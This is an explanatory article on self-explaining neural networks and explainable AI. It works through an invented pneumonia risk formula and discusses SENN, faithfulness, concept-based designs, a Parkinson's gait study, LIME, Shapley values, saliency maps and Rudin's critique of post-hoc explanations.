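# What it means for a neural network to be self-explanatory

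## What it means for a network to explain itself

A neural network is self-explanatory if the computation that produces its output includes an explanation its users can understand. The idea belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, a field that studies models that predict well but are hard to follow. When a bank's network turns down a loan application or a hospital's network rates a patient as likely to die, the people who act on the output and the people affected by it want reasons, but an ordinary network outputs only a number.

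Researchers have never agreed on terminology. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a proposed framework for describing explanation methods, reports that some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, some reverse the relation, and others use the two words interchangeably. *Toward trustworthy AI with integrative explainable AI frameworks* (Finzel, 2025) uses "interpretability" for a system's self-explanatory nature and "explainability" for the ability to account for an opaque system's decisions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as other names for networks with built-in explanations.

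### A function with learned weights

A neural network is a mathematical function. *Understanding understanding* (2020) writes it as y = N(x, W), where x is the input, y is the output and W is the set of weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how the function behaves. The input passes through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products, applies a simple non-linear rule to the sum (such as replacing a negative sum with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It repeatedly compares the network's outputs with known answers and shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error.

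Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, count a neural network as a transparent model because anyone can write down its structure and input-output relation mathematically. Yet the written function does not explain why the network produced a particular output. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, its builders have every weight and can compute every intermediate value, but still cannot say how it distinguishes cats from dogs.

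A network's weights are hard to interpret, partly because there are often millions of them. The size of one weight also means nothing without the others. For example, if a unit replaces negative sums with zero, we can double every weight that feeds it, along with any constant in the sum, and halve the weights on its output, and the network will still give exactly the same answer for every input. The same design also ends up with different weights when it starts from different initial values or is trained on the examples in a different order. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) explains that the weights of individual nodes generally don't correspond one-to-one to rules, because a network represents what it has learned across many nodes at once.

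Observing the network's behaviour does not settle the matter either. The same paper describes a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour fits the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat" equally well. Only pictures with one cue but not the other could distinguish between the two rules.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls a trace of the network's whole calculation the "straightforward explanation" of an output. It accepts this explanation as valid but prefers a compact one, stated in terms of the features that the network learned. Whether a compact explanation exists depends on the task. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose, and Lillicrap and Kording contrast it with Go, for which nobody knows a comparable list. They suspected that networks trained on a complicated world would be hard to describe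 compactly, but left open that someone might find a suitable intermediate language.

Later work has made partial progress with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary models that break a network's internal activity into separate, more readable features. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) still places these tools among methods that rely on approximations rather than on the model's own computation. The pessimism of 2019 was about describing the whole of a broadly capable network. It applies much less to a network with a dozen clinical inputs, or to an account of one output.

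### An invented hospital model

Suppose that a hospital estimates the risk of death for patients admitted with pneumonia. Its model, invented for illustration, first computes a score:

z = −3 + 0.05 × (age − 60) + 1.2 × (low oxygen) − 0.7 × (asthma) + 0.8 × (low oxygen and age 75 or over)

Low oxygen, asthma and the combined condition each count as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A second step turns the score into a risk between 0 and 1:

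risk of death = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A score of zero means a risk of 50%, and lower scores mean lower risks. For an 80-year-old with low oxygen and asthma, the sum is as follows.

| Part of the formula | This patient | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | same for everyone | −3.0 |
| Age above 60 | 20 years | +1.0 |
| Low oxygen | yes | +1.2 |
| Asthma | yes | −0.7 |
| Low oxygen and age 75 or over | yes | +0.8 |
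| Score z | | −0.7 |

The risk is 33%. The same patient without asthma would have a score of zero and a risk of 50%, so the model treats asthma, a chronic lung disease, as protective.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) recounts the real case behind that oddity. Neural networks were much better than traditional methods at predicting which pneumonia patients would do badly. Researchers then found that patients with a history of asthma died less often in the training data. These patients were at higher risk, so they had received faster and closer attention. A hospital that used such a model to decide who could wait would withdraw the care that had produced the pattern. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not where the network will be used.

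A real network has no such short formula. It may have millions of weights, none of them labeled "asthma". The effect shown above as −0.7 would depend on many of these weights together, and its size might vary between patients. Somebody has to design a real network to show what the table shows, or recover that information from the network afterwards.

### What an explanation covers and where it comes from

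The table is a local, or instance-wise, explanation, meaning that it explains one output. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour for all patients: risk rises with age, low oxygen adds 1.2 to the score before the age of 75 and 2.0 from then on, and asthma always subtracts 0.7. Camburu recommends global explanations for finding biases quickly and for discovering knowledge. She also warns that a readable summary can hardly capture every irregularity of a highly non-linear network, so it may be wrong about an individual patient. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) describes an intermediate kind of explanation, which covers a group of similar inputs.

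The right explanation of a single output also depends on the question. Roscher and colleagues distinguish "why is the decision made?" from "why does this case differ from that similar one?" A doctor who wants to know why the 80-year-old has a risk of 33% needs the whole table. A doctor who wants to know why the patient in the next bed, with the same age and the same low oxygen, has a risk of 50% only needs to know that one of them has asthma and the other doesn't.

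Many methods explain an output using attributions, which are numbers that give each input feature's share of that output. Asthma's share is clearly −0.7. The other shares are harder to assign because the last 0.8 arises only when low oxygen and old age occur together. One could credit all of it to oxygen or split it evenly between the two, and the formula doesn't determine which to choose. The shares also depend on the point of comparison. An 80-year-old patient's age contributes +1.0 compared with a 60-year-old's, but nothing compared with another 80-year-old's. Attribution methods such as LIME and Shapley values make these choices by different conventions, so two of them can disagree even about a model whose formula is fully visible.

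LIME and similar methods produce post-hoc explanations, which come from a separate procedure after the network has been trained. The alternative is to build the explanation into the network. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) does this by extending simple linear formulas step by step into more complex models. Ji and colleagues define a built-in explanation as one that arises together with the prediction, from the network's own internal representations and without an external explainer. Camburu notes that a post-hoc method leaves the trained network unchanged, whereas training an explanation and a predictor together alters the predictor, sometimes for the worse and sometimes for the better.

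Camburu uses "self-explanatory" more broadly than the definition at the start of this section. She applies it to any model with a module that generates explanations, including modules that write sentences. Such a module can be part of the same program as the predictor without contributing to the prediction. We can test whether an explanation contributes by changing it and checking whether the output has to change too. Replacing the −0.7 for asthma with +0.7 in the hospital formula raises the patient's risk from 33% to 67%, whereas editing a sentence that a network wrote after producing its score leaves the score unchanged.

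### Faithfulness and plausibility

The model's prediction for the 80-year-old could be explained in two ways. The first explanation is that the risk is considerable because the patient is old, short of oxygen and asthmatic. The second is that the risk is considerable because the patient is old and short of oxygen, and that it would be higher without the asthma. Most doctors would prefer the first explanation, but only the second correctly describes what the model computes.

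In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network actually computes. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation seems reasonable to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst kind, because one that looks wrong would at least put the judge on guard.

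It is also easy to make an explanation sound plausible. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) cite the psychologist Ellen Langer's 1978 finding that people accept empty information if it has the grammatical form of an explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness can't be measured by whether explanations help people work with a system. In their hypothetical example, an explanation tool highlights random meaningful words whenever the system is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the outputs with meaningful words highlighted and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights show how the system computed its output. They also reject asking people to rate faithfulness, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model.

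The remaining option is to test explanations against the network's behaviour, but the two authors found that existing tests rest on assumptions that papers rarely state. Some researchers assume that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Others assume that similar inputs with similar outputs involve similar reasoning, so they look for stability, meaning that similar inputs receive similar explanations. Those who explain by highlighting parts of the input often assume that each part contributes independently. The hospital formula violates the last assumption because it has a combined term for oxygen and age. Its threshold at 75 is hard to reconcile with the assumption about similar inputs, because the score of a patient with low oxygen rises by 0.8 on their 75th birthday for a reason that did not apply the day before.

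Jacovi and Goldberg hold built-in explanations to the same tests as post-hoc ones. They write that "inherently interpretable" is a claim until someone has verified it. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a language network weights the words it reads. Many researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until studies in 2019 cast doubt on them. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that complete faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation approximates the computation, loses information and must therefore be wrong for some inputs. They want researchers to state degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or kinds of input instead. This argument is strong against post-hoc methods but does not apply to the hospital formula, which approximates nothing because it is the entire model. Many built-in designs rely partly on approximation. Ji and colleagues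 note that those for images often attribute the output to a small set of features that earlier layers have extracted, then use approximations to trace the attribution back to the pixels.

### Three demands and who makes them

An explanation can be faithful but useless to the person who receives it. Gilpin and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the software interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that the car was saving a life, and a court wants to trace the cause to assign responsibility. For neural networks in fields such as medicine and science, three demands recur, each with a typical source.

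People who must act on a network's output need **reasons in the terms of their field**. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) gives the example of a clinician with deep medical training and little knowledge of machine learning, who must understand a high-risk alert well enough to decide whether to intervene. Pixel values or unit activations would not help this clinician. Zhang and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to explain in understandable terms, which should come from knowledge of the domain, such as objects and textures for images or recurring motifs for genetic sequences. They do not require the explanation to be short, and even the source code of the Linux operating system is interpretable under their definition. A doctor responding to an alert needs more than that. Gilpin and colleagues suggest a list of the relevant factors in order of concern, a comparison with other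 patients, and a way to see how the prognosis changes if a factor changes. The patient may get none of this, and *Beyond Technocratic XAI* warns that designing for the clinician can exclude the patient, whom the decision affects most.

An auditor asks whether **the outputs move with the inputs as experts expect**. If a patient's oxygen falls and everything else stays the same, the predicted risk should not fall. The auditor can check this by changing one input and running the model again, without examining the network's internals. Auditors also want records of decisions. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026), which deals with a system for blocking fraudulent payments, lists tamper-evident records from which a compliance officer can reconstruct the reasoning behind any decision. But even a perfect record does not show that the decision was sound. To judge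 that, the auditor needs an outside standard, which the known trends of the field provide.

The scientist asks for relations that nobody knew before. Zhang and colleagues argue that when a network outperforms older models, it must have found some unknown knowledge, and that interpretability is a way to reveal it. The pneumonia case shows that "must" is too strong, because those networks also beat the older methods, but part of what they had found reflected how doctors allocate their attention.

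Roscher and colleagues come closest to this division. In their survey of machine learning in the natural sciences, researchers use domain knowledge to turn a readable model into an explanation, keep results in line with established principles ("scientific consistency"), and aim for new insight. But the survey presents these as parts of one scientific workflow, not as the demands of different people. It also says that research that ignores consistency can still produce valuable results, though without a guarantee that a mathematically optimal answer is plausible.

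The asthma term in the hospital model meets the three demands to different degrees. A doctor can read it easily because asthma is an ordinary clinical word. An auditor would reject it immediately because it lowers the predicted risk, while medical knowledge suggests that asthma should raise it. A scientist would find the relation new and surprising, but could not tell from the formula whether asthma or doctors' care protects the patients.

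## Explanations built into the network

The hospital formula is self-explanatory because its calculation is its explanation. Few real problems can be solved with a short sum and fixed weights, so designers of self-explanatory networks try to keep the sum but use neural networks to compute its parts. Whether the sum still explains the network's calculation depends on how freely those parts can vary.

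### From a weighted sum to a self-explaining network

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola start from linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results:

f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ

"Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks" gives three reasons why people can interpret a linear model. Each input is something observed or measured. Each weight shows how much its input raises or lowers the output. The output is a sum with a separate term for each input, so a reader can consider the inputs one at a time.

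Their first extension lets the weights depend on the input. A neural network takes the whole input x and produces a set of weights θ(x) for that case alone. We can rewrite the hospital model this way by dropping the combined term and letting the weight of low oxygen rise from 1.2 to 2.0 at age 75. As with attributions, other ways of assigning the extra 0.8 would give the same scores, so a network could learn any of them.

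The second extension replaces the raw inputs with concepts. A single pixel means little to a person, so the model first computes a few numbers h₁(x), …, hₖ(x), each stating how strongly some larger feature, such as a stroke or a texture, is present. Experts can design these features by hand, or a second network can learn them. The result is the self-explaining neural network, or SENN:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

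The explanation of an output is the list of concept values and their weights. Designers may replace the sum with another rule for combining the contributions, as long as the rule keeps them separate and a larger contribution never lowers the output. The list must also be short enough for a person to read.

### Three requirements and a penalty

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola require explanations to be faithful, stable and explicit. An explicit explanation is one that people can understand immediately. The formula alone does not guarantee these properties. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that a model with unconstrained weights is no more interpretable than any deep network, and the overview *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) repeats the point. If θ(x) can change completely between two almost identical patients, a doctor can't use a weight of 2.0 for low oxygen to predict what would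 happen if the oxygen level changed slightly.

Their remedy is a penalty during training. When x changes a little, f(x) can change because the concepts change or because the weights change. In calculus, the product rule separates the two effects, where ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to each input:

∇f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)∇hᵢ(x) + Σ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x)

In a model with constant weights, the second sum would be zero. The penalty is the size of the second sum, which equals ∇f(x) minus the first sum. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the penalty. A larger λ makes the network behave more like a linear model around each input, but the weights can still differ between distant inputs.

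### What the experiments measured

The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on simple tasks. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's network reached 99.11% accuracy without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty they tried. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, their network reached 78.56%, which they describe as on par with regularised models of its size.

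On data from COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, SENN reached 82.02% accuracy, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. The labels in this dataset were the program's own risk scores, so these figures measure how well the models imitated COMPAS, not how well they predicted reoffending.

They assessed explicitness by inspecting examples. To find out what a learned concept stood for, they looked at the training images that activated it most. One digit concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, and another mostly responded to stylised 2s. In CIFAR10, the concepts corresponded to dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. When the network mistook a deer for a ship, the blue background had counted against "deer", judging by the explanation. They did not test whether other people understood the concepts.

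"Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks" tests faithfulness by removing features one at a time and checking whether the predicted probability falls most for the features with the highest weights. In a self-explaining neural network (SENN), removing a feature means setting its weight to zero. This avoids artificially blacking out pixels, but it makes the test partly circular because the score changes by the feature's weight times its value, θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), by construction, whatever the concept means and however the network arrived at the weight.

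The stability results are more informative. Adding slight random noise to a digit changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001, yet the explanations from post-hoc methods changed visibly. The two authors then searched around each input for the nearby point where the explanation changed most relative to the change in the input, and SENN's explanations changed by far the least. They could search more thoroughly for SENN's worst cases, and allowed only 40 trials for LIME and 200 for the other methods, so SENN's real advantage may be larger. The comparison is cleanest on tabular data, where the concepts were the raw inputs. With learned concepts, they measured distance between concept values for SENN but between raw inputs for the other methods.

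### The constant-feature counterexample

A network can satisfy the SENN formula without explaining anything. Suppose a feature h₀ equals 1 for every input, its weight θ₀(x) is the output of any neural network N(x), and all the other weights are zero. Then f(x) = N(x).

Suppose that N produces the same scores as the hospital model. The two explanations for the 80-year-old with low oxygen and asthma look like this:

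| Feature | Contribution in the hospital model | Contribution with the constant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (always 1) | −3.0 | −0.7 |
| Age above 60 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Low oxygen | +2.0 | 0 |
| Asthma | −0.7 | 0 |
| Score | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The right-hand "explanation" restates the output without explaining it. If the patient did not have asthma, the constant's contribution would rise from −0.7 to 0, but the contribution listed for asthma would be zero in both cases.

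This network passes the removal test for faithfulness perfectly. Removing the constant removes the whole score, and removing anything else changes nothing, as the weights indicate. The network can also meet Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's formal definition of stability, which requires that, close to any input, the weights change by at most L times as much as the features do. L can be any finite number and can differ from input to input, so if the features include the raw inputs, any network without sudden jumps or infinitely steep slopes meets the definition.

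The training penalty is more effective. For the constant-feature network, it equals the steepness of N around the input, so a high λ makes training less likely to put a steep function in θ₀. But a flat network can still be opaque. For example, a digit classifier could give every 7 a score of +5 and every other digit a score of −5, with the score changing only for in-between shapes that never occur in the data. The function is flat around every training image, so the penalty is almost zero even though nobody knows how the classifier recognises a 7.

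Making the constant's weight a single fixed number, as in linear regression, does not remove the problem, because any feature that is never zero can be used in the same way. For example, we could set the weight for age to N(x) divided by the patient's age and set the other weights to zero. The explanation would then attribute every prediction entirely to age.

A criterion called sensitivity rules out both tricks. Lisboa, Saralajew and colleagues (2023), in *The coming of age of interpretable and explainable machine learning models*, start with the three requirements above and add sparsity (a compact explanation), modularity (simple parts that people can understand separately) and model inspection (access to descriptions of the model's properties). They then group more detailed criteria, including sensitivity, under correctness, completeness and comprehensibility. Sensitivity requires that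 if two inputs differ in a single feature and receive different predictions, that feature must appear in at least one of the two explanations. The constant-feature network and the age-only network both fail this test because changing only asthma can change the prediction, yet asthma appears in neither explanation.

The list is less reliable for rating methods. Lisboa and colleagues rated whole classes of methods from their own experience, assuming an ideal version of each. They credit saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, with stability and fidelity, but also cite tests in which a simple shift in the inputs made some maps misleading.

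Later work often keeps the SENN formula but changes the stability condition. Ji and colleagues note that several successors dropped the gradient penalty. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) defines stability by how much the output changes relative to the concepts, whereas the original condition limits how much the weights change. Lisboa and colleagues also limit the change in the output, but relative to the change in the explanation. Their inequality is easier to satisfy when explanations vary more, so satisfying it does not show that similar patients receive similar explanations.

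### When the concepts are opaque

Even a strict penalty on changes in the weights doesn't guarantee a useful explanation if the network can learn its own concepts. Let the first concept be the whole opaque network, h₁(x) = N(x), and fix its weight at 1. The weights never change, so the penalty is zero. The resulting explanation, that concept 1 was strongly present and counted fully towards the output, is uninformative because concept 1 is the output.

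Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed three conditions that learned concepts should meet. Fidelity means that the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input. Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to describe an input. Grounding means that a person can immediately tell what each concept stands for.

To encourage fidelity, they train the network to reconstruct the input from its concepts. This doesn't rule out the trick, because the other concepts can store the information needed for reconstruction while their weights stay at zero. To encourage diversity, they also train the network to keep few concepts active at once. This limits how much the other concepts can store, but not what concept 1 computes.

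Only grounding addresses the problem directly, and they call it the more subjective condition. Their method is to show the images that most activate a concept. If N detects the digit 7, those images will all be 7s, and a viewer may conclude that the concept makes sense. But the images don't show whether the network responds to the diagonal stroke, the missing loop or the average brightness. The concept that responded to stylised 2s in their own experiment is close to this case, because it nearly coincides with one of the answers.

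Attacks on trained networks confirmed that the concepts are a weak point. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) used the original SENN code with 12 concepts and searched for small changes to a digit's pixels that would alter its concept values as much as possible. An altered 9 still looked like the original, but its concept values were close to those of a 2. Across the test set, the concept values of altered images were often closer to those of another digit than the values of unaltered images of the same digit were to each other. The weights θ(x) hardly changed, so checking only the weights would have missed the failure.

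In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) studied such attacks on both SENN and concept bottleneck models, which compute every prediction from scores for named concepts. They proposed adding attacked inputs to the training data as a defence. This can make the concept values harder to disturb, but people may still not know what those values mean.

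### A decision and an explanation as separate outputs

Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, argues that deep networks work mostly by interpolating between very many training examples, so a few readable rules will rarely describe their mechanism. He proposes that a network output both a decision and an explanation, with evidence that the two are connected, rather than making its whole calculation readable. He bases this on how people trust each other. We can't inspect one another's brains, but we accept explanations when we believe they reflect how the speaker reached the decision.

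Elton's example is the diagnosis of lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Two research groups had trained networks on scans for which clinicians had rated visual attributes such as roundness, margin and spikiness. In each network, the same early layers fed separate branches, one for the diagnosis and others for the attributes. Both groups presented the attribute scores as an explanation of the diagnosis. Elton objects that neither group had shown that the diagnosis depended on the attributes, or how much each attribute affected it.

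He proposes to measure the link at the last shared layer. Mutual information is a number that states how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero if the two are independent. For each unit Lᵢ in the shared layer, Elton multiplies its mutual information with the diagnosis D by its mutual information with the attribute Aⱼ, then adds the products over all units:

R(Aⱼ) = Σ MI(Lᵢ, D) × MI(Lᵢ, Aⱼ)

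A score of zero means no single unit is informative about both the attribute and the diagnosis. A high score is weaker evidence than it seems, because it can arise when both correlate with some third property. Suppose large nodules are more often cancerous and more often spiky. A unit that tracks size will be informative about both the diagnosis and spikiness, even if the diagnosis branch responds only to size. Elton himself warns against reading the measure as a flow of information through the network.

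Elton suggests a second check, in which a separate model predicts the diagnosis from the attributes alone. If this model is less accurate than the original network, the original must be using something besides the attributes. If it is equally accurate, the result is inconclusive because of the Rashomon effect, which means that many models can be about equally accurate but rely on the inputs differently. He cites a study of Alzheimer's disease in which networks that differed only in their random starting weights had the same accuracy but produced different explanatory images.

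Elton's paper contains no experiment with either check. In his design, changing an attribute score would not change the diagnosis, because the network does not use the score to make the diagnosis. The network is therefore not self-explanatory in the sense used here. If it had to compute the diagnosis from the attribute scores alone, the diagnosis would depend on them by construction, but the network could not use any information that the attributes leave out.

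His proposal includes two safeguards that SENN lacks. The network would report its uncertainty about both the decision and the explanation, and a "warning light" would alert users to inputs outside the range of the training data. His own work shows why these safeguards matter. He had trained networks to find the L1 vertebra, which radiologists locate just below the last vertebra with ribs, but the networks were brittle, and he suspected that they relied on cues such as a bright object just above the kidneys.

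### Five design families

SENN is one of many designs. Ji and colleagues sort self-interpretable networks into five families according to what a user can inspect:

| Family | What the user can inspect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based | Each feature's contribution to the output | SENN |
| Function-based | Curves or equations that connect the variables | Kolmogorov–Arnold networks |
| Concept-based | Scores for properties that people understand | Concept bottleneck models |
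| Prototype-based | Similarity to representative cases | ProtoPNet, for images |
| Rule-based | Logical rules that the network applies | Logic Explained Networks |

Within the attribution-based family, designers have replaced SENN's penalty with other constraints. B-cos networks build the constraint into the architecture. Each layer multiplies its input by bounded weights that depend on that input, so the layers together amount to one weighted sum of the original features. Attention requires non-negative weights that add up to one. Other networks select a limited number of features and pass only those on. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discuss a text classifier that selects words this way and passes them to a complex second network. A reader can see which words the second network received but not what it did with them. Neural additive models add up a learned curve for each input, without separate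 weights.

Function-based designs make the calculation steps readable. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, each connection between units is a learned curve that users can plot, and each unit adds up the curves that lead into it. Designers then prune the connections that matter little. The first layer is easy to read because its curves take the original inputs. Later curves take sums of earlier curves, which may not correspond to anything an expert can name. Equation-learning networks instead search for one compact formula, which suits problems that such a formula can describe.

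Ji and colleagues warn that a separate structure for contributions doesn't make them meaningful. Without suitable constraints, the contributions may reflect spurious correlations or combinations of several features.

### A Parkinson's screening network from 2026

A recent medical application shows how important it is to name the concepts. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Transparent Parkinson's Disease Screening* (Farfoura, Alkhatib and Connie, 2026) describes a SENN that looks for signs of the disease in the way people walk. Eight pressure sensors in each insole recorded a two-minute walk. The paper reports that the public dataset covers 214 patients and 92 healthy people.

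The network analyses windows of 1.28 seconds. A shared stage turns each window into 128 numbers, from which one branch computes 16 concept values and another computes 16 weights. The network multiplies the values by the weights and adds up the products. Extra training terms encourage the concepts to differ from one another and push most of the weights towards zero. Another term discourages the weights from varying across a batch of training examples. This pushes the weights towards being the same for all patients, whereas the original SENN penalty only encourages them to stay steady around each input.

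The design also departs from the original by passing the sum through another small network to produce a probability. Farfoura and colleagues call the explanation an identity rather than an approximation, which is true of the sum. But nothing in the design makes the last network monotonic, so a positive contribution need not raise the predicted probability of disease, a possibility that the original SENN conditions rule out.

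The network was about as accurate as ordinary networks. Over five training runs, it gave a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person about 91.6% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 86.7% to 96.4%. A network with the same shared stage but no concepts achieved 91.4%, and the best of the four comparison networks achieved 92.6%. The researchers conclude that interpretability did not reduce accuracy, but with intervals this wide, the study could easily have missed a drop of a few percentage points.

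The network detected 91.3% of the patients but correctly cleared only 67.1% of the healthy people. The interval for the second figure is wide, from 48.5% to 85.8%, because each test group had only about 28 healthy people. Training on 70% of the 306 people should also leave 92 for validation and testing combined, yet the reported test group alone has 92. If the test group included people used to tune the decision threshold, the results would be too favourable.

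The concepts had no labels during training. They were named afterwards, from one of the five runs, by correlating each concept with the pressure on eight regions of the feet. All the correlations were weaker than 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper interprets this as a sign that the concepts combine the sensors in complex ways, but such weak correlations also offer little support for any particular name.

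The concept names are also inconsistent. The results section lists the three most discriminating concepts as weaker push-off, impaired balance and variable step length, while the abstract gives midfoot loading, step length and uneven cadence. For the step-length concept, one passage reports negative values for patients and positive values for healthy people, and another reports the reverse.

Farfoura and colleagues acknowledge that no neurologists have checked the names and that they tested the network on a single dataset. They suggest having clinicians label some of the recordings with known gait features, so that the network would learn concepts that experts had defined in advance.

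## Explanations added after training

Developers can also explain a network that has no built-in explanation. They run it on chosen inputs, or compute how its output responds to small changes, and summarise the results as a list of attributions, a highlighted image, a rule or an altered example. Somebody then has to check whether this summary matches what the network computes.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the network around one input with a weighted sum. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on each, and finds the weights that best reproduce the outputs, with a penalty on large weights. These weights are the explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used a version that makes 100 copies by adding random noise to the input.

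The result depends on how far the copies spread. Take the 80-year-old with low oxygen and asthma from the hospital model and vary only the age. If the copies are aged 76 to 84, the best line rises by 0.05 per year, which is the weight in the formula and describes patients very similar to this one. If they are spread evenly from 70 to 90, some fall below 75 and lose the extra 0.8 for low oxygen in old age. The best line then averages over the jump at 75 and rises by about 0.095 per year. The hospital formula doesn't determine which spread to use.

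Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular explanation methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and several gradient methods, all approximate the network locally. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they cover and in how they measure the approximation's error.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. When they are used to explain a prediction, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the patient's score and a baseline score. If the baseline is a 60-year-old with neither condition, whose score is −3.0, then the patient's score of −0.7 leaves 2.3 points to divide among the features.

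One way to measure age's contribution is to add it to the baseline. An 80-year-old with neither condition has a score of −2.0, so age adds 1.0. Another way is to remove it from the patient. A 60-year-old with low oxygen and asthma has a score of −2.5, so age accounts for 1.8. The second figure is higher because setting the age to 60 also removes the combined term.

The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added to the baseline. Three features have six possible orders. Age comes before low oxygen in three of them, where it adds 1.0, and after low oxygen in the other three, where it adds 1.8. Its Shapley value is therefore 1.4.

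| Feature | Added to the baseline | Removed from the patient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +1.0 | +1.8 | +1.4 |
| Low oxygen | +1.2 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| Asthma | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Sum | +1.5 | +3.1 | +2.3 |

All three columns are correct, but they measure different things. The first shows how much a condition or 20 extra years would change the baseline person's score. The second shows how much this patient's score depends on each feature, given the other two. The third divides the 2.3 points among the features so that nothing is left over or counted twice. But in this model, ageing from 60 to 80 adds 1.0 points with normal oxygen and 1.8 with low oxygen, so no patient gains the 1.4 points that the third column assigns to age.

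The general formula for feature j is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include j. The value v(S) is the output when only the features in S have the patient's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

SHAP, the most common software for computing these values, usually replaces the single baseline with many people from the data. It fills in the missing features with those people's values and averages the outputs (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*). The attributions then add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its average output. Mixing the patient's values with other people's can create combinations that never occur in reality, and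 the attributions depend partly on the model's outputs for these combinations.

Each added feature doubles the number of possible sets, so three features have eight sets and 30 have more than a billion. Software therefore usually tries only a sample. Bilodeau and colleagues used 500 sets and 100 background cases for each explanation. For images, they blocked out groups of pixels, which is the software's standard procedure.

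### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image according to its attribution. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score for a class changes when one pixel changes slightly. For the hospital patient, the gradient for age is 0.05 per year. It does not reflect the jump at 75, which is five years away.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe the most common variants:

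- **Gradient × input** multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value.
- **Integrated Gradients** moves in a straight line from a baseline, often a black image, to the actual image. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies them by the difference between the two images. As with Shapley values, the results add up to the difference in output.
- **SmoothGrad** averages the maps for many noisy copies of the image.
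- **Guided backpropagation** computes the gradient backwards through the layers but sets negative values to zero along the way.
- **GradCAM** uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map. Guided GradCAM multiplies this map by the one from guided backpropagation.

A saliency map can show which parts of an image a network is sensitive to without showing how the network uses them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a dog photograph whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct answer, so readers do not notice the problem.

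### Rudin's fidelity argument

Rudin also has a more general objection, which applies to any explanation of a black box, meaning a model that is secret or too complicated to understand. Her argument has five steps:

1. An explanation of a black box is a second model that is meant to reproduce most of the first model's behaviour.
2. If it matched the first model's computation completely, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the original.
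3. People cannot understand the original, so an explanation that they can understand must differ from it.
4. The explanation is therefore wrong for some inputs.
5. Users cannot know whether it is wrong in their case, so they cannot trust the explanation or the black box.

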